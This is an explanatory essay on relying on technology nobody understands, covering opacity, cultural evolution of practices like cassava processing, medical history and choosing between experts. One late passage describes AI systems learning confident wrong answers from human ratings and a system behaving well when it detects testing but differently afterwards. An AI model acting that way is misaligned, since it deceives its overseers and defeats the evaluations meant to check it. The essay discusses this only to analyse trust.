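# Benefiting from Technology That Humans Cannot Comprehend, and Trusting the Outputs of Advanced AI

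## What it means to benefit from something you do not comprehend

People benefit from a technology they do not comprehend when it does something useful for them and they could not explain how. Comprehension here means knowing how a thing works well enough to predict what it will do in new conditions, which takes much more than knowing how to use it. Most use of technology happens without comprehension, as when someone takes a pill or boards an aircraft knowing almost nothing about the chemistry or engineering. This has worked mostly because specialists did comprehend the technology, or because long use had taught people what to expect. Both conditions are less likely to hold for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The makers of today's AI systems often cannot explain a particular output, and a system more capable than its users could propose things that nobody has tried and no specialist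 can assess.

In a list of the dangers of advanced AI on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined showing people of the thirteenth century a correct design for an air conditioner. They could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws they did not know.

They did not know that pressure and temperature are related, or that electricity can turn a motor. In an air conditioner, an electric motor drives a compressor, which squeezes a vapour until it is hot. The hot vapour gives up heat to the outdoor air and turns liquid. The liquid then passes into a region of low pressure, where it evaporates, grows cold and draws heat out of the room. Someone who does not know those two facts has no reason to expect any of this from a drawing of pipes. *Strong uncontainability*,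 an entry on the forum LessWrong, moves the scene to the tenth century. Its householder understands the problem of a hot house and might cleverly propose diverting a stream through the living room. But if he drew the exact blueprint of an air conditioner by chance, he would not expect it to cool anything.

Whether the air conditioner is running matters a great deal. In another version of the example, Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, the sketch fails to convince only until someone switches the device on or explains it. A thirteenth-century family with a working unit would feel the cold within minutes and need no physics to enjoy it. Yudkowsky meant the example as a warning that an AI far more capable than any human could defeat people with a strategy they would not understand even after seeing it. Technology can thus help or harm people who do not understand it, and telling which matters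 in a given case requires asking exactly what those people know.

A family with an air conditioner may know four things about it: how to use it, that it works, why it works, and what else it does. They can easily learn to use the switch, and they can feel that the machine cools the air, at least in the weather in which they have tried it. They do not know why it works, that it also heats the air outside, or what happens when the refrigerant leaks. Someone can have one of these kinds of knowledge and lack another. A physicist who can derive the cooling cycle may be unable to work the remote control, and an engineer who knows why the air comes out cold may never have asked what the refrigerant does to the upper atmosphere. Knowing why a device works helps a great deal in finding out what else it does, but does not guarantee that anyone will find out.

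### Three grades of incomprehension

A technology may be unknown to its user but understood by others, not understood by anyone at present, or impossible for a whole kind of mind to understand. Most people who own an air conditioner today could not explain how it works, but they can ask someone who could. In the thirteenth century nobody could have explained it, although people then had the same brains as people today and could have learned the physics from a good teacher. *strong uncontainability* ends with a chimpanzee meeting an air conditioner, which no teacher could help it understand.

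When a bank refuses someone a credit card, it tells the customer that the system has decided and doesn't give the reasons, though it could find them out. The philosopher Vincent Müller, in *Deep opacity in AI* (2025), calls this "shallow opacity", because the user doesn't know the reasons but others know or could find out. The most familiar example of something nobody understands is now the AI system that drafts a person's letters. It is a neural network, a program that learns patterns from a huge body of data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and neither its developers nor the person sending the letter can trace why it chose one phrase over another. Müller calls this standard or "black box" opacity. He reserves "deep opacity" for cases in which even experts making their best efforts could not possibly remove the opacity.

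The grades matter because they call for different remedies. If somebody knows, the user can ask, pay for the information, or take legal action. If nobody knows, people can do research or wait. If no human could know, neither will help. The people affected may be unable to tell a gap that research would close from one that it never could. A thirteenth-century scholar could not have worked out from the blueprint whether he needed a few years of study or abilities that no human has. Current terminology does not always separate the two cases either. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) divides systems into those opaque in practice, because of their size or the user's lack of skill, and those opaque in principle, which include systems governed by natural laws that people do not yet know. Someone deciding whether to wait would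 need to distinguish these systems from ones that no human could ever understand.

### Whether anything lies beyond every human mind

Nobody has produced an agreed example of a truth that no human could ever comprehend, and some thinkers deny that there can be one. The best known of them is David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he considers the suggestion that human brains may lack the capacity for some theories, as a chimpanzee's brain lacks it for quantum theory. He replies that if "capacity" means speed or memory, people can add both with computers, as they long did with pencil and paper. If it means the range of computations a brain can perform, then brains, like computers, are already universal: with enough time and storage, they can carry out any computation that any machine can. Deutsch argues that all that remains of the suggestion is the claim that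 the world cannot be explained, which he equates with belief in the supernatural. He also told the science magazine Nautilus that any beings able to create new explanations are like humans in the most important way.

Deutsch's argument seems weak in its step from computing to understanding. A person with unlimited paper could carry out, rule by rule, the operations of another mind that understands something, and still not understand it. *Strong uncontainability* dismisses this as a trivial sense of explaining a thing to someone. Dwarkesh Patel raised more practical objections when he interviewed Deutsch for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He doubted that people can expand a brain's speed and memory so easily, and he asked whether everyone can explain what the cleverest people can. By his account, more than a fifth of Americans in a literacy survey could not manage tasks such as finding the expiry date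 on a driving licence. Deutsch's thesis could still be true, since people may have a capacity they never develop, but an undeveloped capacity is of little use to someone who has to decide something this week.

The linguist Noam Chomsky (2020) argues that if humans belong to the organic world, the same properties of mind that give them such scope should also limit which questions they can formulate or answer. He separates problems, which humans can address, from mysteries, which they cannot, and the line between the two depends on the species. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a broader claim. According to *The end of science* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020), he held that every finite thinking system has a built-in structure that restricts what it can represent, so he considered the idea of a mind without limits incoherent.

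The philosopher Colin McGinn went on to name particular mysteries, above all how a brain gives rise to consciousness. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property of the world if its ways of forming concepts do not allow it to understand that property. On his account, humans understand things by breaking them into elements and finding the laws by which the elements combine, but conscious experience does not seem to be something one could assemble from brain cells in that way. On this view, consciousness has an ordinary natural explanation that humans cannot find. In his short essay *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, McGinn calls closure "a fact of nature, a biological law". He is less sure what explains it, and is not persuaded by the idea that every good trait comes with a drawback. That idea is close to Chomsky's reason for expecting limits, so the two agree more on the conclusion than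 on the grounds for it.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, draw the most useful distinction in this debate, between failing to represent something and failing to find it intuitive. Quantum superposition, on which a particle can be in two places at once, is counterintuitive to almost everybody, yet physicists can write down the equations and predict the behaviour of particles with great accuracy. McGinn's evidence that people are closed to the nature of consciousness consists largely of reports of bewilderment, such as a head that "spins in theoretical disarray". Bewilderment shows at most that a true theory would be hard to grasp, not that nobody could discover one. People can also grasp a false theory perfectly well, as astronomers did with Ptolemy's earth-centred system.

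McGinn can reply that calculating is not enough. *Mysterianism Revisited* (McGinn, 2014) argues that understanding a theory differs from understanding what the theory is about, and that people get used to mysteries without the mysteries going away. Boudry and his co-authors read the same history more optimistically. The moving earth and the emptiness of solid matter once seemed absurd too, and specialists in relativity do develop a feel for curved space-time after years of work. But relying on something requires only that people can predict what it will do, not that they develop a feel for it. By the definition given at the start, a physicist who can predict how a quantum system will behave in new conditions comprehends it well enough, even if she cannot picture it. Satellite navigation gets drivers to their destinations even though it depends on curved space-time, which nobody can picture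 the way they picture a falling apple.

Intuition is still worth having. Boudry and colleagues themselves describe the beginner in quantum mechanics who can only trust the mathematics, and the expert who often feels that a result is wrong before she can say why. Someone who depends on a theory without any feel for it doesn't get this early warning of errors.

The same paper also argues against judging the limits of human understanding by what a single brain can do alone, because humans think with writing, instruments, mathematics and one another. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle that took thousands of people to find, but the scientific community does. An alien anthropologist visiting 40,000 years ago might have reported that creatures adapted to slow speeds and weak gravity would never understand curved space-time. He would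 have been wrong, although human biology has hardly changed since. If there is a limit, Boudry and his co-authors expect it to feel like a swamp, with each step harder than the last. They demand that anyone who declares a mystery permanent show that no possible combination of tools and colleagues could help. Probably nobody could prove that, but this does not establish that humans can comprehend everything, and Vlerick and Boudry concede in a footnote that they have not shown it.

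The dispute therefore stays open, but people who must rely on a technology can manage without settling it. If understanding a machine would take fifty years of research, people who want to use it next spring are in much the same position as if understanding it were impossible. There is also an intermediate case. *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science* (Vlerick, 2017) discusses alien scientists whose way of representing the world would be unintelligible to humans, even where humans could represent the same things in their own way. An AI system could similarly give correct answers about matters people are able to understand, but in terms they cannot understand.

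### A proof that nobody could read

Something can also be too large to comprehend even when the concepts involved are familiar. A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers where the squares of the smaller two add up to the square of the largest, such as 3, 4 and 5. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is to determine whether one can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, but not for the numbers up to 7,825. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek proved this in 2016 with a SAT solver, a program that takes a list of yes-or-no conditions and either finds a way to satisfy them all or shows that there is none. There are far too many colourings to check one by one, so the solver ruled them out in large groups and recorded its reasoning.

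Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, put that record at roughly 200 terabytes. Each step in it is a small piece of logic that a patient schoolchild could follow. But a person reading 25 characters a second without stopping would need about 250,000 years to finish it, counting each byte as one character.

Reading the proof could be shared out, as the work on the Higgs boson was. Divided among eight billion people, the record comes to about 25,000 characters each, which takes less than twenty minutes to read, but still nobody would know why the theorem is true. The physicists who found the Higgs boson could each explain their part to the others and fit it into a common picture, whereas the parts of this proof may not form one. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills some ten thousand journal pages, but it has lemmas and leading ideas that a mathematician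 can summarise. Yu and Jia observe that machine-made proofs often lack any such structure, and that, by a known result in logic, some true statements have no substantially shorter proof within a given system. A shorter, more illuminating argument may therefore not always exist.

In terms of the four kinds of knowledge, mathematicians know that the theorem holds, because a cluster of computers can recheck the record in about two days, but they do not know why it holds in any sense that would satisfy them. Someone who understood why would have a good idea of what to expect with three colours instead of two, and the 200-terabyte record offers little help with that. Some mathematicians would not call the record a proof, because they think a proof should give insight. Even someone who sympathises with that view can accept the answer.

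### Opacity, reliance, trust, verification and control

Philosophers call a process opaque to a person who cannot follow or survey the steps that matter, as the credit applicant, the thirteenth-century family and the readers of the giant proof cannot. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, brought the term into the discussion of computer simulations. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) quotes his 2004 wording, in which a simulation is opaque because most of its steps are not open to direct inspection. Humphreys's more exact 2009 definition, which Müller quotes, is relative to a person and a time: a process is opaque to someone at a given moment exactly when that person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process", meaning those that bear on whether its result is correct.

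It is useful to define opacity relative to a particular party and time. The bank's system is opaque to the customer but need not be to the bank, and the air conditioner was opaque to everyone in 1250 but is not now. The word "all" causes more trouble because it makes nearly everything opaque to nearly everyone, including most experts in their own field. Opacity that common cannot by itself be a reason to refuse something. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek narrowed the definition to the steps of the justification, which is closer to what a refused applicant wants to see. The word "relevant" is also hard to apply. Müller notes that nobody can be certain in advance which facts will turn out to be relevant, and the neglected facts are often about what else a device does.

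Relying on an output means acting as if it were correct, whatever one believes about its source. Trust is reliance based on a belief that the source is competent and will not mislead. A commander may rely on a report from a spy he does not trust, because acting on it takes little effort and ignoring it could be ruinous. Verification means establishing, by any method, that an output has a stated property, and it can make trust unnecessary. The family with the air conditioner could use a thermometer to check whether the room is cooler without having any opinion about the machine's designer, though this would verify only the temperature.

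Control is the ability to change what a system does, or stop it, at will. Neither control nor comprehension requires the other. People can unplug a machine they do not understand, and astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second but cannot delay it. Wood and Rebera give an example in which control makes up for opacity. An image-recognition system flags an unarmed man as a threat, for reasons no one can reconstruct. A guard checks the video, sees no weapon, and does nothing. If the same system were in an autonomous weapon out of radio range, no one could intervene, and the same mistake could kill him.

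An opaque process can still be reliable. Doboszewski and Elder recall that scientists came to trust microscopes without first understanding how they worked. They defend using opaque machine learning to make images of black holes, provided that other methods supply independent checks on the results. Those checks give scientists a reason to trust the images without understanding how the system produced them. People who use a system more capable than any of them may have fewer such checks and be less able to judge the ones they have.

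## Practices that worked before anyone knew why

The thirteenth-century family could enjoy an air conditioner only if somebody who understood the physics had built it. But people have also found useful techniques that nobody understood. For thousands of years, cooks in the Amazon made a poisonous root safe to eat without knowing what the poison was, and surgeons used ether for more than a century without a correct account of how it worked. The cooks and surgeons learned from results, and whether people can learn to rely on AI in the same way depends on what made that possible.

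### How a population can learn what none of its members knows

Suppose a hundred households prepare the same root, each a little differently. One grates it more finely, and another leaves it to soak overnight because a visitor came. These variations can be accidental and still be useful. Over the years, some households stay healthier than others, and people copy the healthier ones. They usually copy the whole routine, including parts that do nothing, because they cannot tell which part helped. In the next generation, more households use the better methods, new variations arise, and people again copy those who do best. After many generations, the common method can be better than anything one person could have devised.

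The households in this story can improve the method without understanding it, but they have to do things differently from one another, somebody has to be able to see the results, and people have to copy accurately enough to preserve an improvement. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a 2024 review of laboratory work on the subject, concludes that improvements can build up without accurate causal understanding as long as people selectively copy successful solutions.

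Joseph Henrich, a professor of human evolutionary biology, gives the best-known account of this process, which he calls cultural evolution. He describes experiments on copying in his book *The Secret of Our Success*, excerpted in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*. Someone opens a box with pokes, taps and pulls, some of them apparently pointless, and finds a toy or a snack inside. Children and adults who watch tend to copy the pointless steps too, even when they are alone and the experimenter has told them not to. Henrich thinks humans evolved to copy like this because leaving out a seemingly useless step often put their ancestors in danger.

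The same essay raises an objection to trusting tradition on these grounds. Cultural evolution preserves whatever helped a community survive and reproduce, which need not be true, moral, or even efficient. A step in a traditional practice may persist for centuries because it prevents a disease, or only because the healthiest family in the village happened to do it.

### Bitter cassava

Cassava, also called manioc, is a starchy root that grows in poor soil and survives drought. Its bitter varieties defend themselves with linamarin, a compound stored inside their cells. When an insect bites into the root, the linamarin mixes with an enzyme from the cell walls and produces hydrogen cyanide. Cooks can trigger the same reaction by breaking up the root, so that much of the cyanide forms in the pulp and escapes into the air or the washing water before anyone eats the root.

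The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape and grate cassava roots, then wash the pulp to separate it into liquid, fibre and starch. They boil the liquid into a drink, but leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them into bread. Henrich reports that the women spend about a quarter of their day on this work. *Total cyanide quantification in processing stages of cassava flour* reports cyanide levels for a different, Brazilian method of making dry flour. They fell from about 160 milligrams per kilogram in the raw root to 149 after grinding, 68 after pressing and 5 after roasting. Grinding removed little cyanide by itself, but breaking the cells allows the cyanide to form and escape. A cook who could measure cyanide, and who judged each step by how much it removed immediately, might therefore have dropped the grinding.

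Henrich imagines a Tukanoan cook who decides to find out for herself which steps in preparing manioc she needs. She reasons that the purpose is to remove the bitter taste, and finds that boiling alone does this well enough. Boiling also prevents the vomiting and diarrhoea of acute poisoning, so her family seems fine, and she has more time for her children. But the small amount of cyanide left in the food causes goitre (a swelling of the neck), nerve damage and paralysis of the legs over years. By then she would have little reason to connect the illness with the change in her cooking, and she would hardly ever have seen such poisoning before, because everyone around her used the full method.

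Hugo Mercier and Olivier Morin doubt that the Tukanoans need so much faith in tradition. For *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, they asked Darna Dufour, the anthropologist whose measurements Henrich relies on, whether the final wait affects the taste. She replied that it makes the bread more sour and improves its texture, and that people often remarked on how well a woman made hers. She added that the wait takes time but no effort. The laborious early steps obviously help, since they remove the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness.

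This weakens Henrich's claim that people follow the method on faith, but not his claim that they don't know what it does. Mercier and Morin concede that the Tukanoans may have learned to like sour bread from growing up with it, and suggest offering both kinds to people from other cultures. If the taste did guide the cooks, they were following an immediate signal that happened to accompany a slow benefit, and that works only until someone finds a quicker way to get the taste.

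People in parts of Africa have developed konzo, the kind of harm Henrich's imaginary cook risked. The disease permanently paralyses the legs, usually within days. *Konzo* (Nzwalo and Cliff, 2011) links it to weeks of eating badly processed bitter cassava with little protein, which the body needs to dispose of cyanide. In Kahemba, a badly affected area of the Democratic Republic of Congo, women normally soak the roots for three or four nights and then dry them in the sun for a day or two. *Dietary cyanogen exposure and early child neurodevelopment* reports that they often take shortcuts when crops fail or traders are buying heavily.

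More than 1,000 people fell ill in northern Mozambique during a drought in 1981, and doctors at first suspected a virus. Farmers had sold their processed cassava at a high price, come home hungry and eaten poisonous roots straight from the field. Hans Rosling, a doctor who investigated the outbreak, later wrote that everyone knew cassava needed three days of processing, but nobody had ever heard of anyone being poisoned. The rule had prevented poisoning so well that people no longer had any examples of it.

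Following the rule may not be enough either. Nzwalo and Cliff report that drought can raise the amount of poison in the root until the traditional methods no longer remove enough of it. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases on which people tested something and those on which they use it.

Most of the evidence linking konzo to cyanide comes from comparing communities, and nobody has established exactly how the nerve damage occurs. But researchers know enough to recommend wetting cassava flour before cooking it. *Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages* reports that 30 to 40% of households adopted this method in two Mozambican villages, and fewer in a third village, compared with 68 to 94% in affected areas of the Democratic Republic of Congo. The paper attributes the difference to conditions at the time: the Mozambican villages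 had normal rain and few or no new cases, while konzo struck the Congolese district every year. If so, even people who have been told the reason for a precaution find it easier to adopt when they can see the harm.

### The wheel experiment

Field studies cannot easily show what people understood while a practice was improving, so Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi ran a laboratory experiment in Lille, published in 2019. Students tried to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre sloping track by repositioning the weight on each of its four spokes. Each weight had 12 possible positions, which gave 20,736 arrangements. The students were organised into 14 chains of five, and each had five attempts. Everyone after the first student in a chain began by seeing the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds.

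Two things determine the wheel's speed. It spins up more easily when its weights are close to the hub, and it gets a better start when more weight is at the top and on the right. But moving a weight outwards to improve the start also makes the wheel harder to spin. After their five attempts, participants looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster.

The average final speed rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first participants in the chains to 145.7 for the fifth, out of a maximum of about 154. Understanding did not improve. The average score on the ten questions was 4.60 for the first participants and 4.47 for the fifth, a little better than guessing.

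In another 14 chains, participants could also write down a theory for the next person. This made no clear difference to how fast the wheels improved. Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong, and only six of the 56 people who inherited one received an account of both factors. Those who inherited a theory about only one factor mostly tried wheels that fitted it. They then understood that factor better, and the other worse, than people who had inherited no theory.

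François Osiurak and his colleagues in Lyon suspected that the test was flawed. Participants could answer that there was "no difference" between two wheels, but this answer was always wrong. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, the team recalls thinking that people who expected the three answers to be equally common would lose about a third of the marks for that reason alone. The team rebuilt the wheel, removed that answer and wrote longer tests. In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) report that this time understanding rose along with speed. They conclude that technical reasoning, the ability to work out how physical things behave, helps people learn from others and improve on what they learn.

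A third team ran the experiment in Gothenburg with 90 participants. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, found that scores on the prediction test had no relation to wheel speed. But they also graded the written theories, which improved over the first four generations, and found that people with better theories built faster wheels. In their view, the original test was flawed because it asked participants to compare wheels when they had practised building them.

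The critics have a good case that the Lille team failed to detect some of the participants' understanding, but they haven't shown that this understanding produced the faster wheels. People late in a chain inherit better wheels, which make it easier to write a good theory. Still, the Lille participants tended to place the weights where physical intuition would suggest, which saved them from trying thousands of hopeless arrangements. *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015), an earlier computer experiment, found that reasoning matters a good deal in producing innovations, although groups could make more complex things than any isolated person could in the same time. The three wheel experiments are compatible with the modest conclusion that people can improve a device well beyond what they can explain, and that their partial understanding shortens the search.

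Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood found a similar pattern in a real technology, the bows of the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania whose men use them to get most of their meat. According to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), Harris and Wood interviewed 64 skilled bow makers aged 15 to 77 in five camps. They asked, for example, whether an arrow would fly faster, slower or the same if the string were farther from the inside of the bow. The researchers compared the answers with what engineers know about bows. The makers understood some of the trade-offs but not others, and some of their design choices seemed to follow custom. No group of experts stood out. Older men did not understand more than younger ones, which suggests that decades of making and shooting bows had not taught them the mechanics.

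### Medicines without mechanisms

Like the bow makers, doctors have often used methods they could not explain, although they have usually tested them more deliberately. On 16 October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient having neck surgery in Boston, and within months surgeons in Europe were using it too. They did not wait for a controlled trial, because everyone knew how patients behaved when cut without an anaesthetic and anyone in the room could see the difference.

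The first widely accepted explanation of anaesthesia came around 1900, when Hans Meyer and Charles Overton independently found that the better a substance dissolves in olive oil, the more strongly it anaesthetises. Scientists inferred that anaesthetics act by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells, and most believed this until the 1980s, when Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that the same drugs could block a protein with no fat present, at about the concentrations that anaesthetise animals. Researchers now think that anaesthetics work mainly on proteins that control signals between nerve cells, though they still can't fully explain how this removes consciousness. Anaesthetists therefore used these drugs successfully for most of the twentieth century with the wrong explanation of how they worked.

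Surgeons could see that chloroform put patients to sleep, but had more trouble finding out why a few of them died. James Young Simpson introduced it in 1847, and within three months Hannah Greener, a healthy fifteen-year-old, died under it while having a toenail removed. Doctors argued for decades about whether chloroform killed by stopping the breath or the heart, because the answer would tell them which to watch. In 1911, Goodman Levy finally showed in cats that a light dose could cause a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm. A doctor who didn't know this would naturally give very little of the drug as a precaution, which could itself be dangerous.

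Psychiatrists came to use lithium because of a mistaken theory. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade suspected that a poison in the urine caused mania, a state of extreme excitement. While testing this idea on guinea pigs, he gave them lithium salts, and they became unusually quiet, perhaps because the dose had made them ill. In 1949 he reported that ten manic patients had improved on lithium. Nurses could see patients calm down within days or weeks, and relapse when they stopped taking the drug.

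It is much harder to see whether lithium also prevents later episodes, because the illness comes and goes by itself. Danish psychiatrists tested this in a trial published in 1970 by switching some patients who were doing well on lithium to a placebo, without telling them or their doctors. Within five months, 21 of the 39 patients on the placebo had relapsed, while none of the 45 who stayed on lithium had. Doctors monitor blood levels of the drug because the harmful dose is close to the useful one. Scientists have proposed several mechanisms for how lithium works but haven't agreed on one.

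People took aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. In 1763 the English clergyman Edward Stone reported that powdered willow bark had relieved about fifty people of fevers. He reasoned partly that remedies often grow near the causes of disease, and that willows and fevers were both common in damp places. In 1899 Bayer began selling aspirin, a modified form of a chemical related to one in willow bark. The pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain, fever and inflammation. Prostaglandins also protect the stomach lining, which explained why aspirin could cause bleeding there.

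People who took aspirin for a headache could judge within the hour whether it had helped, but patients cannot tell whether it has prevented a heart attack. A trial of about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks, published in 1988, found that 9.4% of those who took aspirin died of heart or blood-vessel disease within five weeks, compared with 11.8% of those who did not. A doctor relying on memory would almost certainly have missed this difference, even after treating hundreds of patients. In all three cases, doctors did not need to know the mechanism, but they had to test more carefully when the effect was harder to see.

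### How the cure for scurvy was lost

Scurvy killed thousands of sailors on long voyages. In 1747 James Lind, a surgeon on the British warship *Salisbury*, took twelve men with the disease, kept them on the same basic diet and gave each pair a different remedy, such as cider, vinegar, dilute sulphuric acid or sea water. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered quickly, and one was fit for duty after six days, when the fruit ran out.

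Lind blamed scurvy on damp air that blocked perspiration, among other causes, but not on a lack of something in the diet. For long voyages he recommended juice thickened by heating, which destroyed much of the vitamin C that prevents the disease. The navy began to issue lemon juice generally in 1795, and within a few years scurvy had almost disappeared from the fleet.

In the 1860s the British navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with limes from Britain's West Indian colonies. Lime juice is at least as sour as lemon juice, and many people thought that the acid prevented scurvy. But lime juice contains much less vitamin C, and the navy destroyed much of that when preparing and storing the juice. When Harriette Chick and her colleagues in London tested both juices on animals in 1918, fresh lime juice had about a quarter of the protective power of fresh lemon juice, and preserved lime juice had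 almost none.

The juice was nearly worthless, but for years nobody noticed, because steamships had shortened voyages and crews usually reached fresh food before scurvy could appear. A British Arctic expedition that set out in 1875 had no fresh food, and about half of its men developed the disease. An official inquiry blamed the commander for not sending juice with the sledging parties, but men who had drunk it all winter had fallen ill too, and some doctors began to doubt that juice had ever cured scurvy.

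Many of them turned to the theory that scurvy came from tainted tinned meat. Robert Scott's first Antarctic expedition, which left in 1901, inspected its tins for signs of decay, but its men still got scurvy. They recovered after eating fresh seal. In 1907 two Norwegian researchers, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, happened to choose guinea pigs for a study of a different disease, and the animals developed scurvy on a diet of grain. Guinea pigs, like humans and unlike most animals, cannot make their own vitamin C. Researchers could now use them to test foods one by one, and by 1932 they had identified the vitamin.

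The navy had an excellent remedy but could not tell which feature of it mattered. Sourness seemed a reasonable guess, and a supplier who went by it would have chosen the lime. The navy also could not safely change the fruit, the storage method or the length of the voyage, because any of these might affect the unidentified ingredient. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues more generally that imitation can keep succeeding while the situation stays the same, but that adapting a technique to new materials or tasks often requires knowing why it worked. The navy could not easily detect that the remedy had become less effective, either. It had no test for the vitamin and could only see whether sailors fell ill, and on short voyages they stayed well with or without an effective remedy.

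False explanations made this worse. Doctors who believed that tainted meat caused scurvy had a reason to ignore the evidence for fresh food, much as participants in Lille who inherited an incomplete theory stopped trying wheels that did not fit it. A captain who copied the provisions of an older voyage, including the lemons, would have done better than one who changed them to follow the best medical opinion of 1900.

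### When people can safely learn by trial

People did well with practices they didn't understand when they could try them many times, see the results soon, and survive the failures. The thing they were testing was also not trying to influence their judgement. Most of the exceptions above lacked one of these conditions. The poison in half-processed cassava acts too slowly for a cook to notice, and the navy went decades with hardly any voyages long enough to count as trials.

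Much everyday use of AI allows plenty of trials. Someone who asks a system to translate messages or write short programs gets hundreds of results in a few months. But the developer may replace the system with a new version, so part of what she has learned is about a product she no longer uses. Cultural evolution also needs households that do things differently. If millions of people rely on the same system, they may all make the same mistake and have nobody to copy who avoided it. And people would get only one try at some of the most valuable things a very capable system could offer, such as a plan to rebuild a country's power grid.

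People find out quickly when a program crashes, but slowly when it runs well and contains a security flaw. Medical or financial advice, like cassava, can seem good at first and do damage years later. The harm from each failure varies just as widely. A clumsy translation wastes a few minutes. Chloroform killed patients one at a time, so doctors could learn from each death, whereas a faulty design that thousands of factories adopt in the same month could do its damage before anyone had learned anything.

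The condition people have most often been able to take for granted is that the source does not respond to being judged. A cassava root does not change because a cook is watching, so a hundred safe meals are some evidence that the next will be safe, at least while the roots and the method stay the same. Caribou, however, learn to avoid places where they have met hunters, so a hunter who returns to the site of his last success may find none. Henrich describes how the Naskapi of Labrador chose where to hunt caribou by reading the cracks in a heated shoulder bone. He suggests that the cracks helped by making the choice nearly random, and that the practice might have collapsed if people had understood this. It is uncertain whether the practice improved the hunt, but it may have solved a real problem, since past results are a poor guide when the other party adapts to what one does.

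Unlike cassava roots, caribou can adapt to the people who hunt them, and AI systems can adapt even more to the people who judge them. Developers commonly train these systems partly on human ratings of their answers, which strengthens whatever raters approve of, including confident answers that are wrong in ways the raters miss. This can happen without any intention to deceive. A system that could recognise tests and had some reason to want the testers' approval could also behave well during the trials and differently afterwards. Repeating the trials would then produce more good results without showing how the system behaves when it is not being tested.

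## Trust based on experts and track records

Most patients who take an antibiotic have never tested it. They rely on a doctor, who relies on pharmacologists, who rely on chemists and statisticians. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that a patient can rationally believe a drug will work, even when other people have all the evidence, by having good reasons to believe that her doctor has good reasons. Her reasons are about the doctor rather than the drug, but they can be enough, and she would often do worse by judging the drug from the little she knows.

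Hardwig thought that scientists depend on one another in the same way. One of his examples was a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. Nobody could have done the whole experiment alone, and some authors did not know how others had arrived at a given number. He concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it.

But he added that a chain of people deferring to one another must end with someone who has the evidence. If a doctor trusts a textbook's claim about a drug, and the textbook's author took the claim from an older textbook, it's possible that nobody ever tested the drug. There is a similar gap when a hospital trusts a developer and the developer trusts an opaque AI system, because no person can set out the evidence for a particular recommendation. Anyone who relies on that recommendation needs some other reason to expect it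 to be right.

### Choosing between experts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence the novice could use: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified assessors think of them, what interests might bias them, and how often each has been right before. A novice could look for the same five kinds of evidence about an AI system, but most are less informative when no human understands how the system reaches its answers.

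A novice listening to two cardiologists argue cannot check most of their claims, but Goldman suggested that she can notice whether one answers every objection while the other changes the subject. This helps only if people who know more also tend to argue better. A language model can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection within seconds, whichever side it is on. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) cites research in which users took fluent, confident wording as a sign of credibility even when it did not reflect how well supported the answer was.

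Goldman also warned against simply counting experts. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he says, their agreement is no further evidence that he is right, because they would have agreed with him even if he were wrong. Developers train different AI systems by similar methods on much of the same text, so these systems may share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Someone who asks three systems instead of one therefore gains less assurance than she might think.

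Medical boards can certify surgeons because experienced surgeons know what to look for, and because a person who passes a hard anatomy exam nearly always knows the easy parts. An AI system may pass the same exam and then fail at something any medical student can do. Assessors who cannot follow its reasoning can only measure how often it succeeds, so relying on their opinion means relying on its track record.

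A novice might also discount the word of an expert who owns shares in the company whose drug he recommends. The developers of AI systems are under plenty of social and economic pressure, and training on human ratings can also bias a system. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, nevertheless mentions AI systems' freedom from such pressure as part of the case for deferring to them. It is also unclear what would count as an interest of the system itself, or where a novice would look for one.

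The remaining evidence is the source's track record. A novice can use it only if she can tell which past answers were right. Goldman argued that she sometimes can, because some claims that only an expert can make today can be checked by anyone later. Few people can calculate when a solar eclipse will reach Santa Fe, but everybody there can see whether it arrives when predicted. The novice doesn't need to know how the astronomer made the prediction, so she can use the same method on a machine that nobody understands. However, the method covers only claims whose results become known, so a thousand correct eclipse predictions are very little evidence that the source is right about the inside of a black hole.

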